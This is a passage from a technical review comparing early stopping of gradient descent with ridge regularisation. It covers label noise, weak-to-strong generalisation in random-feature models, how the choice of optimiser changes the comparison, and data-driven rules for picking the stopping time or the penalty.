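Sometimes the random labels are facts that the model should remember, the case that originally motivated it. Tuning λ for test error can then leave the model wrong on some of those facts. In the table's first row, the tuned ridge model gets about 17% of the random training labels wrong, whereas the critical kernel gets none wrong at the same test error.

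The choice of loss can matter more than the choice between stopping and ridge. With ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input coordinate, Farné and colleagues calculate a test error of 20.8% for tuned kernel ridge regression and 20.1% for the best possible method, which uses knowledge of how the labels arise. As n/d grows, the error of kernel ridge regression falls only as (n/d)^(−1/2), whatever the kernel or ridge strength, while the best method's error falls as d/n.

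### Image networks that did not need to stop

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained networks on real images. The training set had 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars, each randomly labeled "cat" or "dog", so ε was 0.2. They measured the test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs. The networks ranged from a convolutional network with a fixed random first stage, in which only the output layer was trained, to residual networks with a nominal depth of 28 layers. The number of trained parameters was about 1, 10 or 100 times the number of images. They trained the fully trainable networks for 1,500 epochs with squared loss and no weight penalty.

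The test error of the fixed-feature network and of the smaller or shallower trained networks eventually rose as they fitted the cars' labels. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after they had classified every car according to its random label, and the error then stayed close to that level, so stopping them early would have brought no visible gain.

The result held under different training setups. Five networks with about 2.7 million parameters each, trained with cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped images and a falling learning rate, also reached a stable test error with every car label fitted. For one residual network, the pattern persisted as the share of random labels rose to 80%, although the test error itself changed a lot. When cat and dog labels were randomized instead of car labels, some of the deep networks trained with squared loss got visibly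 worse late in training, but less so than the shallow ones.

The kernel theory shows that such behaviour is possible, since the critical kernel's training path looks much the same, but it does not explain why deep networks behave this way. It assumes a fixed kernel, whereas these networks learn their features, and nobody has shown that training leads them to something like the critical ratio. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that in existing analyses of shallow networks with learned features, by contrast, fitting noisy labels eventually does harm. The experiments also stop before the end point that the theory describes. A network's classifications can match every car's label while its outputs are still some way from +1 and −1, and the squared training loss was still falling slowly after 1,500 epochs.

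Even for fixed kernels, results on images depart from the theory. Farné and colleagues fitted kernel ridge regression to a similar set of cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars, using a Gaussian kernel of adjustable width. In the theory, every kernel below the critical ratio reaches the same error once λ is tuned, but on the images the tuned error depended on the width. The best width parameter was about 4 with a tuned penalty and about 6.75 with almost none. A practitioner therefore cannot decide whether to stop from ε alone.

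### Labels from a weaker model

In the second model, studied in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a wide random-feature network, the student, is trained on labels predicted by a much narrower one, the teacher. The student can become more accurate than the teacher, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers first observed it in language models, with GPT-2 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the student.

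The teacher has m random features and learns from unlimited, correctly labelled data, so its only error comes from its finite width. The student is infinitely wide, starts at zero and is trained on unlimited inputs labelled by the teacher. This setup has no sampling error, so the relevant eigenvalues are the population eigenvalues ρ_i. Let f_i be the coefficient of the true function along the i-th eigenfunction, scaled so that the f_i² sum to 1.

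Oliveira and Paquette calculate both errors. The teacher's width acts like a ridge penalty whose strength λ_m solves

Σ_i ρ_i/(ρ_i + λ_m) = m.

Each term is a ridge shrinkage factor, so λ_m is roughly the m-th largest eigenvalue if the eigenvalues fall off steadily. A very long tail of small eigenvalues also counts, because many small terms add up. Doubling the width lowers λ_m. The teacher's error is

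E = Σ_i f_i² λ_m/(ρ_i + λ_m).

On average over the random features, the teacher keeps the fraction ρ_i/(ρ_i + λ_m) of the true function along direction i. The student keeps a fraction 1 − exp(−ρ_i t) of whatever the teacher passes on. The squared bias of the student is therefore

B(t) = Σ_i f_i² [(λ_m + ρ_i exp(−ρ_i t))/(ρ_i + λ_m)]².

The rest of the student's error comes from the particular random features that the teacher happened to have:

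V(t) = V(∞) · Σ_i w_i(1 − exp(−ρ_i t))²/Σ_i w_i

where w_i = ρ_i/(ρ_i + λ_m)² and V(∞) = λ_m Σ_i f_i² w_i.

At t = 0 the student outputs zero and has an error of 1. As t grows, B falls and V rises, and at convergence B + V equals E because the student has copied the teacher completely. The teacher's random errors are spread over all directions according to the weights w_i. The weights are largest for eigenvalues near λ_m, at the edge of what the teacher can represent, but the many smaller eigenvalues may together account for most of the total weight. To reach a lower error than the teacher, the student has to fit the directions that contain the true function before it copies the errors in the others.

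### The limit on improvement and the time that reaches it

The student cannot recover what the teacher's built-in ridge removed. Dropping V and the exponential from the formulas leaves

student's error ≥ Σ_i f_i² [λ_m/(ρ_i + λ_m)]² ≥ E².

The second step holds because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. A teacher with an error of 1% can therefore train a student with an error of 0.01% at best. The same argument works for a ridge-trained student, since ridge also never amplifies what the student gets from the teacher.

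Oliveira and Paquette show that early stopping reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, when inputs are uniform on a sphere and the true function has only degree-k components. With m = d^α and α > k, the teacher's error is of order d^(−(α−k)). The student reaches an error of order E² at the stopping time given earlier, t = (ln m + ln(1/E))/ρ, where ρ is the eigenvalue for degree k.

The stopping time need not be exact. Suppose the activation is ReLU, k = 2 and m = d⁵, so E is of order d^(−3). Stopping when the student has learned the components up to degree 2 gives an error of order d^(−6), which is E². Continuing until it has learned degree 4 gives an error of order d^(−5), still a large improvement on the teacher. By degree 6 the student has passed the teacher's capacity edge, and its error is of the same order as the teacher's. Stopping before degree 2 is much worse, because the student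 has learned almost none of the true function.

The formulas behind these results treat the random features as if their coordinates were normally distributed. Oliveira and Paquette assume, without proving it, that the errors of the actual ReLU networks approach the calculated ones as d grows. Simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions matched the formulas closely.

Medvedev and colleagues need no such assumption, but their guarantee for ReLU networks is weaker. They prove that the student's error can be as small as about E^1.49 for very wide teachers, and of order E² for linear networks. Their upper bound shows an improvement only when m exceeds about d^(2k), compared with d^k in Oliveira and Paquette's calculation. They also prove that the student's error is at least ¾E² for the actual random networks at every stopping time, and that the same bound holds for students trained with convex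 penalties such as ridge.

### A ridge-trained student

The formulas for B and V also apply to a student trained with a ridge penalty if we replace 1 − exp(−ρ_i t) with ρ_i/(ρ_i + λ). Suppose the true function lies along a single direction with eigenvalue 1, and there are also 100 directions with eigenvalue 0.01 and 100,000 with eigenvalue 0.00001. A teacher with m = 1,000 features then has an error of 0.00109 and λ_m ≈ 0.00109, and most of λ_m comes from the 100,000 smallest eigenvalues. The table gives errors in millionths.

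| Student's training | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient flow, t = 13.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Ridge at its best, λ = 0.0006 | 2.8 | 9.7 | 12.6 |
| Ridge at λ = 1/13.7 | 4,750 | 0.2 | 4,750 |
| Full training | 1.2 | 1,088 | 1,089 |

The lower limit E² is 1.2 millionths, so the stopped student is close to the best possible result. Its stopping time comes from the formula above, with no further tuning. The best ridge student has nine times the stopped student's error, because fitting the true function to within 0.1% requires a λ so small that the student also copies most of the teacher's errors in the 100 middle directions.

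Converting the stopping time to a ridge penalty with λ = 1/t would be a serious mistake here, because the resulting student leaves out about 7% of the true function and has more than four times the teacher's error.

The middle directions cause most of the difference. Without them, the best ridge student would have an error of about 2.5 millionths, compared with 1.0 millionth for gradient flow. So a ridge penalty may do nearly as well if there is nothing to copy in the directions whose eigenvalues lie between the target's and λ_m.

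### Targets with no single good stopping time

The student can fail in two ways when the true function has components of several degrees. Oliveira and Paquette give an example of each, with a large component of degree 2 and a small one of degree 4.

In the first example, the teacher has m = d³ features, too few to learn the degree-4 component, which makes up a share of order 1/d of the function's mean square. The teacher misses this component almost entirely, so its error is of order 1/d. The labels contain hardly any trace of degree 4, so the student cannot learn it at any stopping time, and the best student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor. A small teacher error therefore does not guarantee that a student can do much better.

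In the second, the teacher has m = d⁵ features and can learn both degrees. The degree-4 component has a share of order d^(−5), and the teacher's error E is of order d^(−3). With either component alone, the student could reduce the error to order E², but no single stopping time achieves this when both are present. The student takes a time of order d⁵ to learn the degree-4 component, and by then it has also copied the teacher's degree-4 errors from fitting the large component. If it stops sooner, it misses the degree-4 component. Either way, its error is at least of order d^(−5), or E^(5/3), rather than d^(−6).

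In the second example, the student can still have a much smaller error than the teacher. Oliveira and Paquette prove that the gap is some power of d if the teacher can learn every component and the student stops anywhere between the highest degree in the target and the teacher's capacity edge.

### Why the two models favour different methods

In the random-label model, the signal and the noise are both spread evenly over the input directions. With two examples per input coordinate, the eigenvalues h range from about 0.17 to 5.8 without a gap. At ε = 0.2, the best factor h/(h + R_c) is about 0.11 at the bottom of this range and 0.80 at the top, so even the strongest directions should be shrunk by about 20%. Ridge provides exactly these factors, and gradient flow approximates them very closely.

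When the labels come from a weak teacher, the student should keep nearly everything along the target's directions and as little as possible along the others. Early stopping's exponential shrinkage does this much better than ridge. If the true function were spread over many directions, down to the limit of the teacher's capacity, stopping early would help the student little, because the signal and the teacher's errors would lie in the same directions.

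The built-in ridge also acts at a different point in each model. With random labels, it acts in the learner, shrinking the fit to the noise, and can make both stopping and an explicit penalty unnecessary. In the weak-teacher model, it removes part of the signal from the labels before the student trains on them, and full training always returns the student to the teacher's error. A wider student does not change this, but a wider teacher does, because it lowers λ_m.

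Even when labels are known to be wrong, the choice between stopping and a ridge penalty therefore depends on whether the signal is concentrated in directions that the errors mostly avoid. If that is unclear and training starts at zero, these examples support stopping, because its classification error was 0.013 percentage points higher where ridge was better, while ridge's squared error was nine times as large where ridge was worse.

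## Allowing for the optimiser actually used

Most of the results so far describe gradient flow, but training software takes finite steps, often with momentum or random batches. Sometimes correcting the stopping time is enough to account for this. In other cases the optimiser changes the shrinkage factors in a way that no single ridge strength can compensate for.

### Steps of finite size

After k steps of constant size ε, gradient descent leaves out the fraction (1 − εs)^k of the full fit in a direction with eigenvalue s. Gradient flow at t = εk leaves out exp(−ts). If ε is at most 1/s₁, gradient descent leaves out slightly less, and

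exp(−ts) − (1 − εs)^k ≤ (ts)² exp(−ts)/k.

To see why, we can multiply (1 − εs)^k by exp(ts). Since t = kε, the product is the k-th power of (1 − εs)exp(εs). This base is at least 1 − (εs)², so the product is at least 1 − k(εs)², which equals 1 − (ts)²/k.

The bound is largest at ts = 2, where it equals 0.54/k for a run of k steps. A run of 100 steps therefore differs from gradient flow by at most 0.0054 in any shrinkage factor, whereas replacing gradient flow with ridge can change a factor by 0.204.

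Gradient descent converges only if ε is below 2/s₁. When ε is between 1/s₁ and 2/s₁, 1 − εs is negative for the largest eigenvalues, so the coefficients in those directions overshoot on one step and fall short on the next. The table compares several ways of reaching t = 19.

| Eigenvalue | Gradient flow | 100 steps of 0.19 | 10 steps of 1.9 | Ridge, λ = 1/19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.651 | 0.950 |
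| 0.1 | 0.850 | 0.853 | 0.878 | 0.655 |
| 0.01 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.160 |

The large steps hardly affect the weak directions, but they badly distort the fit in the strongest one. Stopping one step earlier gives 1.39 times the full fit in that direction, and stopping one step later gives 1.31 times. The strongest direction converges no faster than a direction with eigenvalue 0.053 would, so the leading directions are no longer fitted first.

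Checking for this requires only the product εs₁, with ε in the right units. In the earlier conversion, a learning rate of 0.01 on mean squared error corresponds to ε = 0.02. The largest eigenvalue, s₁, was 8, so εs₁ = 0.16 and gradient flow approximates the full-batch path well.

### Step-size schedules

When the step size changes during training, the fraction left out is the product

φ = (1 − ε₁s)(1 − ε₂s) … (1 − ε_k s).

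The order of the steps does not matter. If no step exceeds 1/s₁, the argument above still applies, and φ differs from exp(−ts) by at most s² exp(−ts) times the sum of the squared step sizes, where t is the sum of the step sizes.

As mentioned earlier, the stopped solution still solves a generalised ridge problem if training starts at zero. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, give the penalty in a direction with eigenvalue s as

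q = sφ/(1 − φ),

provided that φ ≠ 1 wherever s is positive. In the run with steps of 1.9, the penalty in the strongest direction is 0.54 after ten steps and −0.28 after nine, while 1/t is about 0.05. Sonthalia and colleagues connect such negative penalties with the finding that the best ridge strength is sometimes negative.

They also prove, as a partial converse, that a single gradient step from zero gives the ordinary ridge solution if the step size in each eigen-direction is 1/(s + λ). This explains how the methods are related, but it is not a practical way to train because it requires knowing the eigen-directions.

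A step size that decays quickly keeps t small. With step sizes ε, ε/2, ε/3 and so on, 1,000 steps give t = 7.5ε and 10,000 steps give 9.8ε. With ε, ε/4, ε/9 and so on, t never exceeds 1.65ε, so even an endless run amounts to early stopping. If ε = 1/s₁, such a run fits at most 16% of a direction whose eigenvalue is a tenth of the largest.

Sonthalia and colleagues prove that, for an isotropic signal and steps of at most 1/s₁, stopping early helps if the step-size schedule would eventually leave out a smaller fraction than tuned ridge does in every direction with a positive eigenvalue s. Tuned ridge leaves out λ*/(s + λ*). If the steps decay too quickly, the schedule may never get below that fraction, and then stopping early can only make the fit worse.

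### Momentum

For ordinary momentum of strength γ, the earlier rule that replaces t with t/(1 − γ) assumes small steps. How small they must be depends on the direction. The fraction r_k left out after k steps follows

r_{k+1} = (1 + γ − εs) r_k − γ r_{k−1},

and it oscillates when εs exceeds (1 − √γ)². For γ = 0.9 this threshold is only 0.0026. With a step size of 0.01, the coefficients therefore oscillate in every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.26. These oscillations shrink by about 5% per step whatever the eigenvalue, so they have mostly died out after a hundred steps. The rule remains accurate in much weaker directions once the first few dozen steps have passed.

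Nesterov's accelerated method increases the momentum as training goes on, using strength (k − 1)/(k + 2) at step k. Sheng and Ali study its limit for small steps, in which the natural measure of time is T = k√ε. The shrinkage factor is

1 − 2J₁(T√s)/(T√s)

where J₁ is a Bessel function, a wave whose swings slowly get smaller. In weak directions the factor is about T²s/8, so the amount fitted grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred Nesterov steps fit about as much of a weak direction as 1,300 plain steps of the same size.

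The matching ridge strength is therefore proportional to 1/T², rather than to 1/t as for gradient flow. Sheng and Ali use λ = 1/T² and prove that the root-mean-square distance between the two coefficient vectors is at most 87.5% of the ridge vector's length. The bound is this loose because λ is too small for the weak directions, where ridge keeps a fraction of about T²s of the least-squares coefficient and Nesterov's method keeps an eighth of that. Setting λ = 8/T² removes this mismatch and lowers the bound to about 55%.

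| Eigenvalue | Nesterov, T = 10 | Plain flow, t = 12.5 | Ridge, λ = 8/T² | Ridge, λ = 1/T² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.990 |
| 0.264 | 1.132 | 0.963 | 0.767 | 0.963 |
| 0.1 | 0.825 | 0.713 | 0.556 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.111 | 0.500 |

At the eigenvalue 0.264, Nesterov's method overshoots the full fit by 13%, the most it ever does in this limit.

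For an isotropic signal with both methods tuned, Sheng and Ali prove that the coefficient error of Nesterov's method is at most 1.5991 times that of ridge, compared with 1.0786 times for plain gradient flow. No constant bound holds away from the best stopping time. In strong directions, the squared bias of Nesterov's method falls only as (T²s)^(−3/2), while ridge's falls as (T²s)^(−2).

Momentum can thus remove early stopping's main advantage over ridge, the exponentially small bias in the leading directions. Finite steps restore some of that advantage because they multiply the part left out by a further factor of roughly (1 − εs)^(k/2).

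The error can also fall, rise and fall again during training. Sheng and Ali calculated error curves for 500 examples, 100 features and eigenvalues proportional to i^(−ν), with ν between 0.1 and 2. They found the largest oscillations for the steeper spectra, and advise care when combining acceleration with early stopping.

They also analyse ordinary momentum tuned to the smallest eigenvalue. Their bound relative to tuned ridge is about 9 when all eigenvalues are equal and grows with s₁/s_p. They suspect this growth is an artefact of their proof, since the two kinds of momentum behaved similarly in their examples.

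### Conjugate gradients

Conjugate gradients is a fast iterative solver for large least-squares and ridge problems. The widely used Python library scikit-learn uses it by default for ridge regression with sparse features (Hucker, Reiß and Stark, 2025, *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression*). BFGS, another common solver, produces the same iterates on a ridge problem if its initial Hessian approximation is a multiple of the identity matrix and it finds the best step length exactly. Stopping either solver before it converges adds early stopping to the ridge penalty.

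With no penalty and a start at zero, the fraction left out after k steps is a polynomial P(s) of degree k with P(0) = 1. For gradient descent, the step size fixes this polynomial in advance. Conjugate gradients instead uses the polynomial that minimises

Σ_i P(s_i)² z_i²/s_i

where z_i is again v_i'X'y/n and the sum runs over the positive eigenvalues. Half of this sum is the part of the training loss that further training could remove. Because z_i contains the labels, the shrinkage factors depend on them too.

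The first step of conjugate gradients multiplies the full fit in each direction by a factor that depends on the full fit itself. For example, suppose two directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. If the full fit is 1 in both, the factors are 1.01 in the strong direction and 0.10 in the weak one. If the full fit is 0.1 in the strong direction and 10 in the weak one, the factors are 9.2 and 0.92. The second step reaches the full fit in both cases. The bias and variance formulas from earlier sections do not apply here, because they treat the shrinkage factors as independent of the noise.

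Hucker and colleagues avoid this by using the data to define time. Their measure is ρ, the downward slope of P at s = 0, which they compute from the algorithm's output. For gradient flow, this slope is t. In the example, ρ is 1.01 or 9.2 after one step and 11 after two. In sufficiently weak directions, conjugate gradients keeps a fraction of about ρs of the fit, so λ = 1/ρ is the natural match.

Their main theorem compares conjugate gradients at ρ = 2t with gradient flow at t, for t of at least 1/(2s₁). The in-sample prediction error of conjugate gradients is at most 25.9(1 + C) times that of gradient flow, where C depends only on the eigenvalues. It follows that the best point on the conjugate-gradient path has at most 43.7(1 + C) times the error of the best ridge fit with λ up to 2s₁. (The path includes straight lines between successive iterates.)

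C stays bounded as p grows for typical random-matrix spectra and for eigenvalues that decay exponentially or as i^(−a) with a > 1. For a < 1 it can grow with p, and Hucker and colleagues confirm that this growth reflects a real difference between the noise terms in their error bounds. With r large eigenvalues of at least 1 and many small ones, C may be large if the small ones add up to much more than r, so a wide eigenvalue gap alone does not guarantee a good match.

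These constants are too large to guarantee much in practice. For eigenvalues 1/i², the bound allows the error of conjugate gradients to be about 100 times that of gradient flow. The actual errors were much closer in a simulation by Hucker and colleagues with 400 examples and 500 features, where 20 population eigenvalues were 100 and the rest were 1. They applied the solvers to a ridge objective with λ = 3 and averaged over 1,000 runs. The lowest error of conjugate gradients was slightly above that of gradient descent and ridge, but conjugate gradients reached it in far fewer steps than gradient descent needed.

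They also predicted bacterial riboflavin production from the activity of 142 genes, using 1,000 random splits into 50 training and 21 test observations. This time conjugate gradients did best, though the minima were again similar. No theorem bounds the error of gradient flow by that of conjugate gradients, and Hucker and colleagues do not expect one to hold in general. Conjugate gradients can use the labels to find relevant directions that the eigenvalues alone do not reveal.

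### Random batches

Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani approximate stochastic gradient descent on random batches of m examples by stochastic gradient flow, which is gradient flow plus random noise with the same covariance as the noise in the batch gradients. The coefficients, averaged over the choice of batches, equal those of gradient flow at the same t. The bias is therefore the same and λ = 1/t still applies, but the batches add variance proportional to ε/m.

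This variance depends on the residuals, the differences between the labels and the current fit. If the model can fit every label, the residuals and the batch noise both shrink toward zero as training continues. Otherwise, the coefficients keep fluctuating around the least-squares solution.

A rough calculation shows which directions suffer most. Suppose that the residuals have variance σ² and that a direction has converged. With small steps, the batch noise gives its coefficient a variance of about εσ²/(2m), which adds sεσ²/(2m) to the in-sample prediction error. The label noise adds σ²/n. The ratio of the two is

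εsn/(2m),

so batch noise matters most in the leading directions, where full-batch gradient descent is at its most accurate.

With the 5,000 examples and batches of 50 from the worked conversion, batch noise adds about eight times as much error as label noise in the strongest direction. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth of its value for the last ten epochs lowers this ratio to 0.8. Those epochs barely affect λ, but they remove most of the batch noise. A ridge fit has no batch noise, and no choice of λ can reproduce it.

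Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani compared stochastic gradient descent with ridge on 100 examples with 500 correlated features, using batches of 20 and a step size of about 0.0002. At λ = 1/t, the coefficient error of stochastic gradient descent was at most 1.72 times that of ridge anywhere on the path. Their theoretical curve for stochastic gradient flow reached 2.56 times the ridge error. When they chose the point on each path where bias and variance balanced, the ratio was 1.0032. Larger steps and smaller batches increased the differences.

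Neither this analysis nor that of Sheng and Ali covers adaptive methods such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each coefficient. This scaling generally changes the directions in which the coefficients evolve independently, so adding up an Adam run's learning rates does not give a matching ridge strength.

### One pass through the data

Wu and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once can have a much smaller or much larger error than full-batch gradient descent, depending on the problem, even when the full-batch run stops at its best time. By contrast, under the conditions given earlier, the error of full-batch gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge.

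One-pass descent limits the training time t. It makes only n updates, and Wu and colleagues cap the initial step size at 1/(4Σ_i ρ_i), where ρ_i are the population eigenvalues. They halve the step size after every n/log(n) updates, so t cannot exceed about n/(2 log(n) Σ_i ρ_i). This is too short for signals with much of their strength in weak directions. For eigenvalues i^(−2) and a signal of smoothness r = 0.1, one-pass descent has an error of order n^(−0.2), up to logarithms, compared with n^(−0.29) for full-batch descent.

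One-pass stochastic gradient descent avoids the extra ridge penalty that the weak directions add in full-batch descent. Every update uses a new example, whose weak features hardly overlap with those of earlier examples, so what the model has learned in the weak directions hardly affects the next residual. The leading coefficients can therefore keep moving towards their true values.

This happens in the earlier example by Wu and colleagues, which has one eigenvalue of n^(−0.9) and very many tiny ones. The error is at least of order n^(−0.2) for full-batch descent but at most of order log(n)/n for one-pass descent.

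These rates describe the limit of very large n, but at ordinary sample sizes full-batch descent has the lower error. With a million examples, fitting the first direction takes a time of about 1/s = 250,000, and the paper's one-pass schedule provides only about 36,000. One-pass descent therefore leaves 87% of the signal unfitted, for an error of about 0.75, compared with the 0.04 given earlier for full-batch descent without label noise. By the same calculation, one-pass descent has the lower error only beyond around 10^30 examples. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for full-batch descent, but this example gives no practical reason to prefer a single pass.

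Wu and colleagues also identify spectra for which full-batch descent is never worse by more than a constant factor. For any threshold, the sum of the eigenvalues below it must be at most a constant times the threshold times the number of eigenvalues above it. Exponential decay and power laws with a > 1 meet this condition, but a spectrum with one large eigenvalue followed by very many tiny ones does not.

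### Losses other than least squares

For most other losses, the curvature changes as the coefficients move, so training no longer splits into fixed directions with known shrinkage factors. The results that still hold are bounds on the distance between the two paths.

Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar (2018), in *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths*, prove that the two paths stay close at every point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and training time is scaled to the inverse of the penalty. Strong convexity means that the curvature stays above some positive number in every direction. Least squares is strongly convex only if every eigenvalue is positive, which excludes all problems with p > n.

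A weaker bound needs only a smooth convex loss f. Let b be the solution after gradient descent from zero, with steps small enough that the loss never rises. Paik and colleagues call the following a basic inequality:

f(b) − f(z) ≤ (||z||² − ||b − z||²)/(2t)

for every coefficient vector z. The proof adds up how much each step changes the squared distance to z.

Now let u be the minimiser of f plus the ridge penalty at λ = 1/t. Because the penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least 1/t,

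f(b) − f(u) ≥ (||u||² + ||b − u||² − ||b||²)/(2t).

Setting z = u in the basic inequality and combining the two gives

||b − u||² ≤ ||b||²/2.

The distance between the ridge solution and the stopped vector b is therefore at most 71% of the length of b, so the angle between them is at most 45 degrees and b is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge vector. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives these limits for all smooth convex losses. In least squares, however, the stopped vector is between 1 and 1.2985 times as long as the ridge vector at λ = 1/t.

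A factor of 3.415 can matter a lot in logistic regression, where the length of the coefficient vector determines how confident the predictions are. If ridge gives an example a probability of 73%, a vector in the same direction but 3.415 times as long gives it 97%. The predicted class is the same, so comparing classification errors would not show the difference.

Paik and colleagues also use their inequality to bound prediction error for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic and Poisson regression. When the true coefficients have bounded length, gradient descent stopped at a suitable time has excess error of order √(p/n), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the rate for ridge. In their experiments with linear, logistic and Poisson regression, the stopped and penalised fits had similar paths and prediction errors.

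The inequality extends to mirror descent, which measures distance differently from ordinary gradient descent. One version of mirror descent multiplies the coefficients at each step instead of adding to them, and it corresponds to an entropy penalty rather than a ridge penalty. If the loss is linear in the coefficients, early stopping and the entropy penalty give identical paths.

In logistic regression with more features than examples, the model can usually classify every training example correctly, and the coefficients then grow without limit as training continues. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues find that the distance between the stopped and ridge solutions in this setting tends to zero in a commonly studied case but can grow to infinity in the worst case.

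They also prove that gradient descent with the best stopping time approaches the true class probabilities as n grows, if the inputs are normally distributed and the logistic model is correct. If run to convergence, its expected logistic loss on new data is infinite. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the logistic loss and classification error on new data were both close to optimal at a suitable stopping time, and rose once the model began to fit every training label.

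## Choosing the stopping time or the penalty from data

Comparing the methods at their best settings assumes that the signal and the noise are known. In practice, the stopping time and the ridge penalty have to be chosen from the data. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* notes that choosing its best stopping time would require validation data. Several rules avoid the need for validation data by making assumptions about the noise or the signal.

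A small example with 500 training points, 23 features and noise of variance 1 shows how the rules differ. If u_i is the i-th column of U, then w_i = u_i'y is the component of the labels in direction i. The table gives the sum of w_i²/n for each group of directions. Noise should contribute about σ²/n = 0.002 per direction, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the signal.

| Eigenvalue | Directions | Sum of w_i²/n | Expected noise | Estimated signal |
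| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 3.198 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.898 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| 0.004 | 20 | 0.044 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Another 0.954 of the labels' mean square lies outside the span of the features, so no choice of coefficients can fit it. If the 20 weak directions contain no signal, gradient flow has its lowest in-sample prediction error, 0.0064, at t ≈ 26.

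### Holding out data

The simplest method is to hold out part of the data, train on the rest, and measure the held-out error every few steps. The step with the lowest error gives the stopping time. For ridge, one fits a solution for each λ on a grid and chooses the λ with the lowest held-out error. This works without knowing the noise variance or the spectrum, as long as future inputs come from the same population.

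Holding out data for validation shrinks the training set, which shifts the best setting. For an isotropic signal, λ* is proportional to 1/n, so a ridge strength tuned on half of the data is about twice as large as the best one for all of it. By the earlier formula, using it unchanged on the full data raises the error by up to 12.5%. Cross-validation with five or ten folds leaves more data for training, but Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that it can still be significantly biased when p is comparable to n.

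### Rules that need the noise variance

For a fit that is linear in the labels, Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) corrects the training error for the noise it has absorbed:

training error − σ² + 2σ²·(degrees of freedom)/n.

Its expected value is the in-sample prediction error. In the example, the estimate is lowest at t ≈ 30, where the true error is still 0.0064.

Raskutti and colleagues proposed a rule that needs only the eigenvalues and σ². Their complexity measure is the square root of (1/n) Σ_i min(s_i, 1/t), and training stops just before it exceeds 1/(2eσt), where e is 2.718. Squaring both sides and multiplying by σ²t gives the condition

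(σ²/n) Σ_i min(1, ts_i) > 1/(4e²t).

The left side is roughly the variance of the fit, since it counts the directions that training has largely fitted. The right side falls as 1/t, as does the paper's bound on the squared bias, which assumes that the true coefficient vector has length at most 1. For a length of B, the right side is multiplied by B².

This rule depends on the labels only through σ², so the stopping time doesn't account for which directions contain the signal. In the example, B² is about 1.88 and the rule stops at t ≈ 8.9. The direction with eigenvalue 0.1 is then only 59% fitted, and the error is 0.013, twice the minimum. For kernels whose eigenvalues follow a power law, the rule still achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to constants. Replacing 1/(4e²) with 1/16 in the same condition and setting t = 1/λ gives a rule for choosing the ridge penalty λ.

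Raskutti and colleagues compared their rule with SURE and with holding out half of the data. They used the V-shaped function from their earlier simulation, an estimated noise variance and 10,000 trials per sample size. Above about 50 examples, their rule had the lowest error. They caution that it relies on the true function belonging to the chosen kernel's class, so the other two may be more robust. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) adapts the rule to training that starts from an existing model, replacing B with the distance between the starting function and the target.

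The discrepancy principle, an older idea, stops training when the training error falls to the noise variance σ². But the average squared noise in a sample fluctuates around σ² by about σ²/√n, and this fluctuation can exceed the error one is trying to control. Later versions weight the squared residual in each direction by the shrinkage factor at some time T, which suppresses the directions that are mostly noise. These versions are sensitive to T and stop training too soon if it is too small or too large.

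In *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, Nguyen and Mücke (2026) require the condition to hold at T = t, et, e²t and so on up to n. They prove that the resulting stopping time reaches the optimal rate without knowing how smooth the signal is. In simulations with 1,000 examples, the single-T rule stopped earlier and varied more between repetitions. The new rule requires on the order of n³ operations with a full kernel matrix and nM² log n with M random features, where the procedure also chooses M.

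For ridge regression on random features, *Adaptive Regularization for Random Features* (2026) lowers λ along the grid λ = 1/(hk), k = 1, 2, 3, …, with h fixed, and compares neighbouring fits to decide when to stop. Under λ = 1/t, these penalties correspond to evenly spaced stopping times t = hk, like the iterates of gradient descent.

### Where generalised cross-validation fails

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each example from a fit to all the others and averages the squared errors. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) approximates the result from a single fit:

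GCV = training error / (1 − df/n)²

where df is the degrees of freedom, the sum of the shrinkage factors. Neither needs σ². In the small example df is only about 5 out of 500, so GCV nearly equals SURE plus a constant and also chooses t ≈ 30.

GCV and leave-one-out cross-validation are both reliable for ridge even when p is comparable to n. Gradient descent is also linear in the labels and has almost the same shrinkage factors, so Patil and colleagues asked whether both estimates are also reliable for early stopping. They simulated 3,000 examples with 1,500 or 6,000 independent standard normal features, an isotropic signal with r² = 5, noise of variance 1 and a step size of 0.01. With 6,000 features, GCV moved far from the true error as training went on, while leave-one-out stayed close to it throughout.

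Patil and colleagues also derive the limits of the true error and of GCV as n and p grow in proportion. For the two simulations, their formulas give the following values, which include the noise in new labels.

| Steps | t | True error, p = 1,500 | GCV | True error, p = 6,000 | GCV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 4.15 | 4.55 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.77 | 1.82 | 4.33 | 10.4 |
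| 1,000 | 10 | 1.85 | 1.90 | 4.45 | 18.8 |

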